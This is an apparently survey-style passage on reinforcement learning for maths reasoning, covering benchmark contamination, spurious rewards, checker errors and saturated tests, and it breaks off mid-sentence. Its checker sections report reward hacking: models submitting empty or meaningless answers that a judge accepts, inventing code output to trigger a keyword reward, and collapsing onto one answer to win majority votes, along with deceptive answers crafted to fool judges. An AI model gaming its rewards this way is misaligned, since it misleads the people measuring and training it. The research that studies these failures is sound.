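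The choice of task probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Better working earns more reward when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that can answer without working succeeds equally often whatever style of reasoning it uses, so the reward puts no consistent pressure on what it writes. This fits the contrast Yu and colleagues found between many of their puzzles and the hardest MATH problems, and it may be why Wen and colleagues saw their clearest gains on the AIME.

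## How much of a high score comes from having seen the questions?

Contamination (the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data) can raise a test score at two stages. The base model may already have memorized some of the answers, and reinforcement learning may then make it rely on them more, because a recalled answer earns full reward. Developers do not normally reward a model on the test questions themselves, so the second effect requires that practice on one set of problems make the model better at recalling answers to another.

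### Answering a question from its first half

When a model must answer at once, as in Mang and colleagues' test, a correct answer could come from memory or from good guessing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more specific test in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cutting off benchmark questions partway and letting models continue the text. For example, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B invented a different question.

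The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics and many researchers use as a starting point for reinforcement learning. LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems released in May 2025, after the model came out.

| Test | Rest of question reproduced exactly from the first 60% | Right answer from the first 60% | Right answer from the whole question |
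|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC, 83 questions | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

On the AMC questions, the model got 44 of 83 right when it saw the whole text and 36 when it saw only the first 40%. On the 2024 AIME, it got four right either way. On the 2025 AIME, held after Alibaba released the model, it got five right from whole questions and none from the first 60%.

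Llama 3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions and none of the AMC ones from the same prompts. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from a similar test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Given the first 80% of each question, three Qwen models answered 58% to 60% of MATH-500 correctly and at most 3.3% of the 2025 AIME. Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are just good at completing text in general. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside mathematics, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama.

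This is strong evidence that Qwen models saw many of the older questions, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. A model that remembers a question may also be able to solve it. Some truncated questions can also be answered without any memory of them. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B answered 15.0% of MATH-500 when given only the first 60% of each question, although the base version could reproduce very few of the questions. The test also misses some contamination. Tu and colleagues point out that a model may have seen a close paraphrase, which would help it answer the question but not reproduce the wording.

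The test is also less informative for finished models than for base models. Given the first 60% of each question, the base version of Qwen3-14B reproduced the rest for 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions and 48.2% of the AMC ones. The finished version did so for 7.4% of the MATH-500 questions and none of the AMC ones. Its later training may have weakened its memory of the questions, or may only have taught it to answer a user instead of continuing a text.

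### Rewards that carry no information

The Qwen models' familiarity with MATH-500 became important in mid-2025, when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves almost as much from meaningless rewards as from correct ones. They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only what earned the reward between runs. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

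| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 points |
| its answer matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts something in the answer box | +13.8 |

The effect depended on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also gained from most of these rewards, but not from the random ones. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained almost nothing from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and saw the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama.

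Rewards decided by coin toss change a model in a consistent direction, even though the expected advantage of every response is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping, and Wu and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose a token had probability 0.85 when the model produced it, and the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. GRPO stops pushing the probability up once it passes $1.2 \times 0.85 = 1.02$, and stops pushing it down once it falls below $0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.68$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, clipping only ever cancels downward pushes. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the probability tends to rise. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and this bias does not build up because the probability can reach both.

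Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability among possible tokens, and that the model learns nothing from the rewards themselves. Rewards for wrong answers need a further explanation, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the right ones, so the reward often goes to mostly correct reasoning.

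### Memory or method?

The two groups agree on the role of clipping but disagree about what it strengthened. Shao and colleagues argue that it strengthened the model's habit of working through problems in code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model could not run, so it predicted the output. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on spurious rewards raised the proportion with code above 90%. Without any training, making the model begin its responses with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same sentence lowered the score of the instruction-following Llama 3.1-8B by 21.6 points.

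A rough calculation suggests that the switch to code explains less than half of the gain from coin tosses. If 95% of responses had used code and each style had kept its original success rate, the score would have risen to about 59%, a gain of 10 points rather than 21. The two success rates come from different questions, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with rewards it could earn only by avoiding Python. The gain from the answer-box reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers did not. They present code as one of the habits that training can bring out, along with others such as less repetition.

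Wu and colleagues think that training mainly brought out memorised answers. A better method would also help with new questions, while memorised answers would not. Shao and colleagues' own results on the AIME fit memorisation better. On the 2024 exam, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, which none of the models could have seen, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, at most little more than one question.

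For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems at random, such as a chain of ten additions, multiplications and divisions involving fractions and squares. No model could have seen them. The answers were often long decimals, so a reward of 0 or 1 would almost never have paid out. They used a graded reward instead. With $a$ the model's answer, $b$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant,

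$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right).$$

Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and even less on ten-step ones. Rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

The experiment shows that correct rewards can improve a model's performance on unseen problems and that random rewards may not. It is weaker evidence about why random rewards worked on MATH-500. A long calculation offers little choice of method, so random rewards might have failed here even if they worked on MATH-500 by bringing out a useful habit the model already had. Arithmetic with a graded reward also differs quite a bit from competition problems marked right or wrong.

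A third explanation is that training recovered a score the model could have had from the start. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had underestimated their models' scores before training, and that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt. Wu and colleagues' measurements support this argument. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when they put each question in the standard chat format, which the base model had not learned to use, and 72.2% when they left the format out. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards and 78.5% after training with rewards for correct answers. The two groups did not use identical settings, but on these numbers random rewards added nothing to the base model's best score, and correct rewards added about six points.

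This explanation is compatible with contamination, because the chat format also interfered with recall. Given only the first 40% of each question, the model correctly answered 41.2% of MATH-500 without the chat format and 10.0% with it. Training that overcame this interference could have restored access to memorised answers as well as to ordinary skill.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall inside the network by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. On MATH-500, training raised the probability the model gave to the correct answers but lowered the probability it gave to the text as a whole, as if it had learned to jump to the answer. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers then located the change by copying parts of one version into the other. Restoring three of the middle layers to their state before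 training lowered accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that the model had answered correctly only after training. On LiveMathBench, the same operation left accuracy unchanged at 70%.

The choice of questions weakens the first comparison. Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Undoing part of the training would tend to hurt performance on such questions whether the model had begun to recall answers or to use a better method. The unchanged result on LiveMathBench makes recall the more likely explanation, but another experiment gives a better idea of how much recall there was. They built a detector for the internal signs of recall and, wherever it fired, halved the activity of 50 neurons associated with those signs. It fired on 79 of the 128 newly correct MATH-500 questions, and on none of the 130 questions from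 the 2025 AIME and LiveMathBench.

When the neurons were weakened, the model lost 19 of its 128 newly correct answers. That is 3.8% of MATH-500, much less than the gain of more than 20 points from spurious rewards. This figure is closer to a minimum for the effect of memory than to an estimate of it, because the model may also recall answers by other routes. The small improvement on LiveMathBench also needs an explanation other than memory. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

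Recall of previously seen questions, a better choice of method and recovery from an unsuitable prompt probably all contributed to the gains on MATH-500. Under any of these explanations, the gains are poor evidence of improved reasoning. The models were all small by current standards, and the dramatic results come from one model family. The findings are a reason to distrust claims that rest on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 alone, but they do not show that correct rewards work in the same way as random ones.

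### The same problem with different numbers

As further evidence against memorisation, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) tested this systematically in *VAR-MATH* and found that its accuracy fell.

Yao and colleagues rewrote problems from AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME as templates. In one AMC question, two cyclists 45 miles apart ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and they meet 27 miles from the first one's home, which is the answer. In the template, the speeds are $X$ and $30-X$, with $X$ between 10 and 20, and the answer becomes $1.5X$. Yao and colleagues derived each such formula by hand and produced up to five versions of every problem. They could do this for 37 of the 40 AMC questions and 24 of the 30 from the 2024 AIME. Their 2024 AIME set contains 126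 questions, six more than five versions of each of the 24 would give, so the other six original problems seem to have been kept unaltered.

A lenient score averages over all versions. A strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model gets every version right. In the table, the first model in each group is an untrained base model.

| Model | AMC23 | Lenient | Strict | AIME 2024 | Lenient | Strict |
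|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 23.9 |
| | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score. Their headline result is that it averages 47.9% lower than the original score on AMC23 and 58.8% lower on the 2024 AIME. They describe these as drops for models trained with reinforcement learning, but the figures match the averages for the six 7-billion-parameter models in their tables, and one of those, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had no such training. Excluding that model, the average drops are 38.5% and 56.6%.

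A model can show a large strict drop without having memorised anything. Suppose a model has never seen any of the problems and solves each version independently with probability 0.9. Its original and lenient scores would both be 90%, but it would get all five versions right only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Its strict score would be 34% below the original, a larger drop than Skywork's or DAPO's on AMC23. Strict scoring changes the numbers in the problems and also requires several right answers instead of one. Asking the original question five times and requiring five right answers would separate the two effects.

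Unreliability of this kind is a weakness, and the strict score measures it fairly. The lenient score is the better guide to memorisation, because only the numbers change. On AMC23, the lenient score was between 2.6% and 17.0% below the original score for the five trained 7-billion-parameter models. It was 38.5% below for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the model that depended most on the original numbers was the one without reinforcement learning.

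DAPO-Qwen-32B, the answer-only version of Qwen2.5-32B, kept almost all of its improvement from training when the numbers in the questions were changed. Its AMC23 score was higher than Qwen2.5-32B's by 58.9 points on the original questions and 58.3 on the altered ones. On the 2024 AIME the gains were 42.9 and 43.0 points. If training had mainly taught the model to retrieve stored answers, most of the gain should have disappeared when those answers became wrong. The results are less clear for Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gained slightly more on the altered AMC23 than on the original, 31.7 points against 28.7, but on the 2024 AIME it gained 23.2 points on the original questions and only 14.4 on the altered ones.

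Results on the 2025 AIME suggest that even a drop under lenient scoring can have causes other than having seen the questions. DAPO-Qwen-32B's score on that exam fell from 37.3% to 32.2% when the numbers in the questions were replaced. This was a bigger drop than on the 2024 exam, although the 2025 exam was new to its base model. Competition problems use numbers that work out neatly, so replacing them may make the arithmetic harder. Chance may also have contributed, since the model's score on the original questions varied by about 5 points between samples.

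Testing with altered numbers can also miss some contamination. A model that had memorised the solution to the cyclist problem, not just the number 27, could apply the same steps to new speeds. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A student who practises on past papers does much the same, but testing whether someone can find a method requires problems whose method is new to them.

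Yao and colleagues also tested four much larger models from 2025, including DeepSeek's updated R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini at its high-effort setting. All four scored 100% on the original AMC23 and at least 98.2% on the lenient version. On the 2024 AIME, their lenient scores were 2.7% to 5.5% below the original ones, so having seen the exact numbers can explain only a few points of their scores. Their strict scores were lower still, between 69.5% and 78.1%. If R1 had been equally likely to solve every version, its lenient score of 82.3% would have implied a strict score of about 38%. Its actual strict score was 73.7%, so its failures were concentrated in a minority of problems, and it solved most of the others consistently. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

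### Training that hides the evidence

Outsiders rarely know what a developer's training data contained, so they look for signs in the finished model that it has seen the test questions. Most detection methods assume that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning removes much of this evidence while leaving most of the score inflation.

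Researchers deliberately contaminated models with test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's solutions, with or without half of the questions from six tests in the training data, and then applied GRPO. The tests included AMC23, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Data for imitation | Data for GRPO | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | No GRPO | 38.4% |
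| No test questions | No test questions | 40.5% |
| No test questions | Includes test questions | 39.7% |
| Includes test questions | No GRPO | 47.2% |
| Includes test questions | No test questions | 45.6% |

Training a model to imitate solutions to the test questions raised the average score by almost 9 points. Using the same questions only in GRPO, with a reward for the right answer, did not raise it, though a similar experiment with a Llama model showed a gain of about 2 points. These GRPO runs were short, and longer ones could have a larger effect. The difference still makes sense, because a worked solution gives the model far more information than a reward of 0 or 1. This suggests that the most damaging exposure comes before answer-only training begins.

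Wang and colleagues then tested ten detectors. They scored each by how likely it was to rank a question from the training data above one the model had not seen, so 50% is no better than guessing. Before GRPO, the best detector averaged 89.1%, and a simpler one based on the probability of the model's responses reached 75.5%. After brief GRPO training on clean questions, these figures fell to 80.1% and 61.3%. After 156 steps, the simpler detectors were close to guessing. R1-Zero was trained for more than 60 times as many steps, so detectors of this type would be unlikely to find anything in a model trained similarly.

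After clean GRPO, the contaminated model still benefited from having seen the questions, scoring 5 points higher than a model that had gone through the same two stages without them. Clipping was again responsible for weakening the probability-based detector, which lost only 2.2 points instead of 14.2 when Wang and colleagues removed clipping from GRPO. They attribute this to clipped training raising the model's confidence in its correct responses to unseen questions until it matches its confidence on questions it trained on.

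Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. The researchers took four models that could already reason at length and trained them on solutions to the test questions. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, improved from 48.4% to 60.1%. The best detector averaged between 52% and 66% across the four. Training had raised the models' confidence about as much on similar unseen questions as on the seen ones, which left little difference to detect.

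Better detectors may catch some of the contamination that older methods miss. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) tests ways to detect questions that a model saw during reinforcement learning. On two sets of logic puzzles, the older methods were little better than guessing, and a new one called Self-Critique consistently beat them. It worked best on questions with few signs of earlier exposure. Popular mathematics tests are harder to check because their questions have been online for years and a model may have seen them at several stages of training. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release copies of their models from earlier in training, before reinforcement learning has hidden the signs of exposure.

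## Can a model be rewarded for an answer that is wrong?

A model can be rewarded for a wrong answer if the answer checker mistakenly accepts it. This allows a more direct form of reward hacking than unsound reasoning or memorised answers, which can earn full reward even when the checker works perfectly. The reward rises while the model gets fewer answers right. The risk depends mostly on whether the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

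### Two kinds of checker, two kinds of error

A rule-based checker puts the final answer in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. A model judge is a language model used to check whether the two answers are equivalent. Either can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong. One problem is to count the points where the diagonals of a convex polygon with $n$ sides cross inside it, if no three diagonals meet at the same interior point. Each set of four corners determines one crossing, so the reference answer is $\binom{n}{4}$. A model answered $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same number written out, and the checker rejected it. In another case, the reference answer was $\pi/4$ and the checker rejected 45°.

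The second error is rarer with fixed rules, but it happens. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.

Huang and colleagues measured how often checkers accept wrong answers and reject right ones, using answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these closely matched the verdicts of two human annotators on a sample. Three common rule-based checkers were right about 99% of the time or more when they accepted an answer. The number of right answers they rejected varied with the problems.

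| Source of the problems | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|
| MATH | 5–8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 5–11% |
| DeepScaleR | 6–14% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 12–22% |
| General science | 42–65% |

The paper's headline figure is that rule-based checkers miss 14% of right answers. This matches the average on mathematics for the simplest of the three checkers, which mainly compares strings. The other two missed 7% to 8%. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

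Many rejections have nothing to do with mathematics. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, and four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the figures do not show how many correct answers go unrewarded in training.

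### Training against a model judge

A model judge can accept some correct answers that fixed rules reject. Huang and colleagues combined the two by sending an answer to a judge only after a rule-based checker had rejected it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. With rules alone, its best average score on six mathematics tests was 55.0. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge raised this to 57.3.

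They next fine-tuned the judge to recognise equivalent answers. This made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward suddenly rose, but true accuracy, measured by having GPT-4o grade the same responses, did not, and it later fell steeply. The model had learned to submit answers that were almost empty or made of meaningless text, and the judge accepted them. Even the best version of the model from before the collapse scored only 55.6. On a second collection, Skywork-OR1, training with the fine-tuned judge gave 55.5, against 58.7 for rules alone.

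The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem. When the rules were combined with the fine-tuned judge, 98.3% of the ordinary DeepScaleR answers they accepted were right, and they accepted 97.3% of the right answers. With the ordinary judge, the figures were 98.6% and 96.8%. A test made of ordinary answers contains few of the strange ones that a model may learn to produce when they earn reward.

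Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of deceptive answer and tested them on many judges. One kind fooled a small mathematics model acting as a judge 77.9% of the time. The ordinary judge that had worked well in training also accepted more than a fifth of the answers of several kinds. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, was too weak to find this judge's flaws, which a stronger model might have exploited.

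Not every fine-tuned judge failed in training. Using one developed by other researchers raised the Skywork-OR1 score to 60.6. A third judge, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was hardly ever fooled by the deceptive answers. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that deceptive answers have more opportunity to influence a judge's verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning.

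### How much error can training tolerate?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or destroy its accuracy, even if they are rare at first.

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, in both cases at random. A right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

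$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, a difference of $J = 0.2$. Because right answers still earn more, training should move in the right direction, but more slowly. At 50% the reward carries no information, and above that wrong answers earn more.

Random errors also tend to cancel when a training step combines many questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that the errors push the model's parameters in unrelated directions, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The correct rewards push in a shared direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of questions. In the paper's measurements, reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the update, but reversing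 the same proportion by a shared rule, which targeted the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, destroyed that direction.

Full training runs tolerate less error than this theory suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4. The Qwen result may also overstate how much error other models tolerate, because Qwen2.5 models can improve on MATH-500 even with some kinds of meaningless reward. Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones when Rad and colleagues trained a model to write programs. With $J$ held at 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6% when most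 were acceptances of wrong ones. It solved 20.8% with a perfect checker.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used sums of decimal numbers to test checker errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. One checker rejected every right answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. Another checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, almost every response passed, so the model could gain little reward by becoming more exact, and its accuracy stopped improving. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first, but the model's final accuracy was worse. The one-sided reward seems to have taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

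Accuracy was lowest when the checker accepted any response containing a particular word associated with programming. The model began to write code that it could not run and to invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Accuracy was higher, at 64.3%, when the accepted word was associated with polite openings, because the model could add that word to a correct solution.

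The difference depends on how often responses containing the word are right, compared with other responses to the same question. When the word tends to accompany wrong answers, rewarding it spreads a bad method if the word is common at the start, but a rare word usually disappears before it can do harm.

Using an accurate checker on every tenth step largely prevented the loss of accuracy in the milder cases. The programming case required the checker on every second step, and the model usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct work.

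### When the majority answer becomes the reference

Some training methods don't need reference answers to be supplied. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer serves as the reference. A response earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. Training on the test questions without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorized some of those questions, but Llama 3.1-8B also improved, from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME and from 23.3% to 32.3% on the AMC.

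The majority answer is often wrong at first. Gupta and Joshi report that it was right on only 37% of questions at the start of training, although 92% of the rewards were correct. The rewards were more accurate because even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly get no reward. But the 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose that three of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 12 are all different and wrong. Twelve of the 16 rewards are correct, but the three responses that agree each get an advantage of +2.08, while the right one gets −0.48.

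Repeated training on a question the model usually gets wrong can make the wrong answer permanent. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses a model whose responses are either right, with probability $p$, or wrong. In groups of three, two right answers outvote a wrong one with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and two wrong answers outvote a right one with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.4$, these are 28.8% and 43.2%. Training therefore pushes towards the wrong answer more often, which lowers $p$ and makes the next wrong majority more likely. When $p$ is above one half, the same process favours the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result, that the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

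These results treat each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson and colleagues found that when the batch was large, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. At the checkpoints they examined, majority-vote rewards changed the model in nearly the same direction as true ones, although training on true answers still gave a better final result.

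Majority voting works as a reward until the model's sampled answers share the same errors. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that early gains from majority voting matched those from training with the correct answers. On a collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to end its responses with the same answer almost regardless of the question. This guarantees agreement, and because the error raises the reward on every question, it does not cancel out across a batch.

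*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that earned full reward for two wrong answers. It correctly calculated that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. This is the reverse of a correct answer that the reasoning doesn't support.

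In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with several rewards that a model generates for itself, including rewards for confidence. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the initial majority answer to every question was wrong. On larger sets, some outside checking helps. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that a tool has verified, so a popular wrong answer can lose. According to Gupta and Joshi, weighting votes this way beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, although at most 39% of the answers the tool approved were right.

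### Whole-number answers and free-form answers

A model is very unlikely to be rewarded for a wrong answer to an AIME question if a rule-based checker compares the answer with a correct reference. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which leaves almost nothing to interpret. Even the tolerant checker in Xin's audit rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000, though it accepted all 206 when the reference was 10,000 or more. For an AIME answer, its tolerance is less than 0.1, which is too small for it to accept a different whole number.

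On AMC test sets that store whole numbers, a checker can occasionally reward a wrong answer even when it compares the numbers correctly. If a question asks for $m+n$ instead of the fraction $m/n$, a model that finds $1/9$ instead of $3/7$ still earns the reward, because both fractions give 10.

Whole-number answers give less protection when a model judge reviews answers that the rules reject. DeepScaleR contains many numerical competition answers, yet the fine-tuned judge accepted responses from Qwen2.5-7B there that contained no meaningful answer. A program could block this on AIME questions by rejecting anything other than a whole number in the permitted range before it reaches the judge.

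Choosing a checker is harder when answers are free-form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that rule-based checkers and model judges both work for training on mostly numerical competition answers, but that a strong model judge becomes highly important when answers are harder to compare. Using such a judge makes reward hacking a realistic risk, whereas fixed rules mainly reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, which includes algebraic expressions and tuples. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

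## What does a saturated mathematics test still show?

A near-perfect score shows that a model can usually find the right answers to questions of that kind. It can no longer be used to tell which of two leading models is better, and on its own it is not evidence that their reasoning is sound. Competition tests became saturated in 2025, and a much harder test followed in September 2026. By then mathematicians were also grading whole proofs by leading models, a more direct way to check whether models with high scores reason poorly.

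### From MATH-500 to FrontierMath

The easier tests saturated first. In January 2025, R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. The four largest models that Yao and colleagues tested later that year answered every AMC23 question correctly. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME.

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath to last longer. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original, unpublished problems for it, and leading models solved under 2% of them at its launch in November 2024. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Tier 4 problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program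 could check.

The best score when Tier 4 launched was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro's score a few months later, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the next score in the table. The last three scores come from QbitAI.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
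| Summer 2026, revised test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Summer 2026, revised test | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| September 2026, revised test | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure to 98% and calls the test saturated, and Epoch agrees. The model also solved the one problem that no model had solved, so AI systems have now correctly answered every Tier 4 problem at least once.

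Forecasts of model performance soon became outdated. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that many runs of many models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath. Another 32 runs of GPT-5 had added only one problem. The estimate of less than 70% may well have been right for the models of that month, but within a year newer models had passed that level even on the hardest tier.

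Tier 4 is much harder than the AIME but, like the AIME, scores only the final answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and earns one point if the answer is right. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning first, but the explanation earns no points. Models had solved only three of the problems by the time Tier 4 launched, and QbitAI notes that those solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. GPT-5.4 later solved a problem by using a 2011 preprint to bypass the work that the problem's author had intended, although using earlier results this way would be good scholarship in a research paper.

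The last problem to be solved is a more encouraging case. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote it, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is one expert's opinion of one solution, and the score doesn't show how the other problems were solved.

Contamination is also a concern, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI. The difference is not statistically significant, but a leak would be expected to raise the score on the 28 problems OpenAI could see, and that score was the lower of the two.

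### Why the last few points mean little

Suppose a model gets 38 of the 40 questions on AMC23 right. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, a standard formula due to the statistician Edwin Wilson gives a 95% interval for the model's success rate on all such questions:

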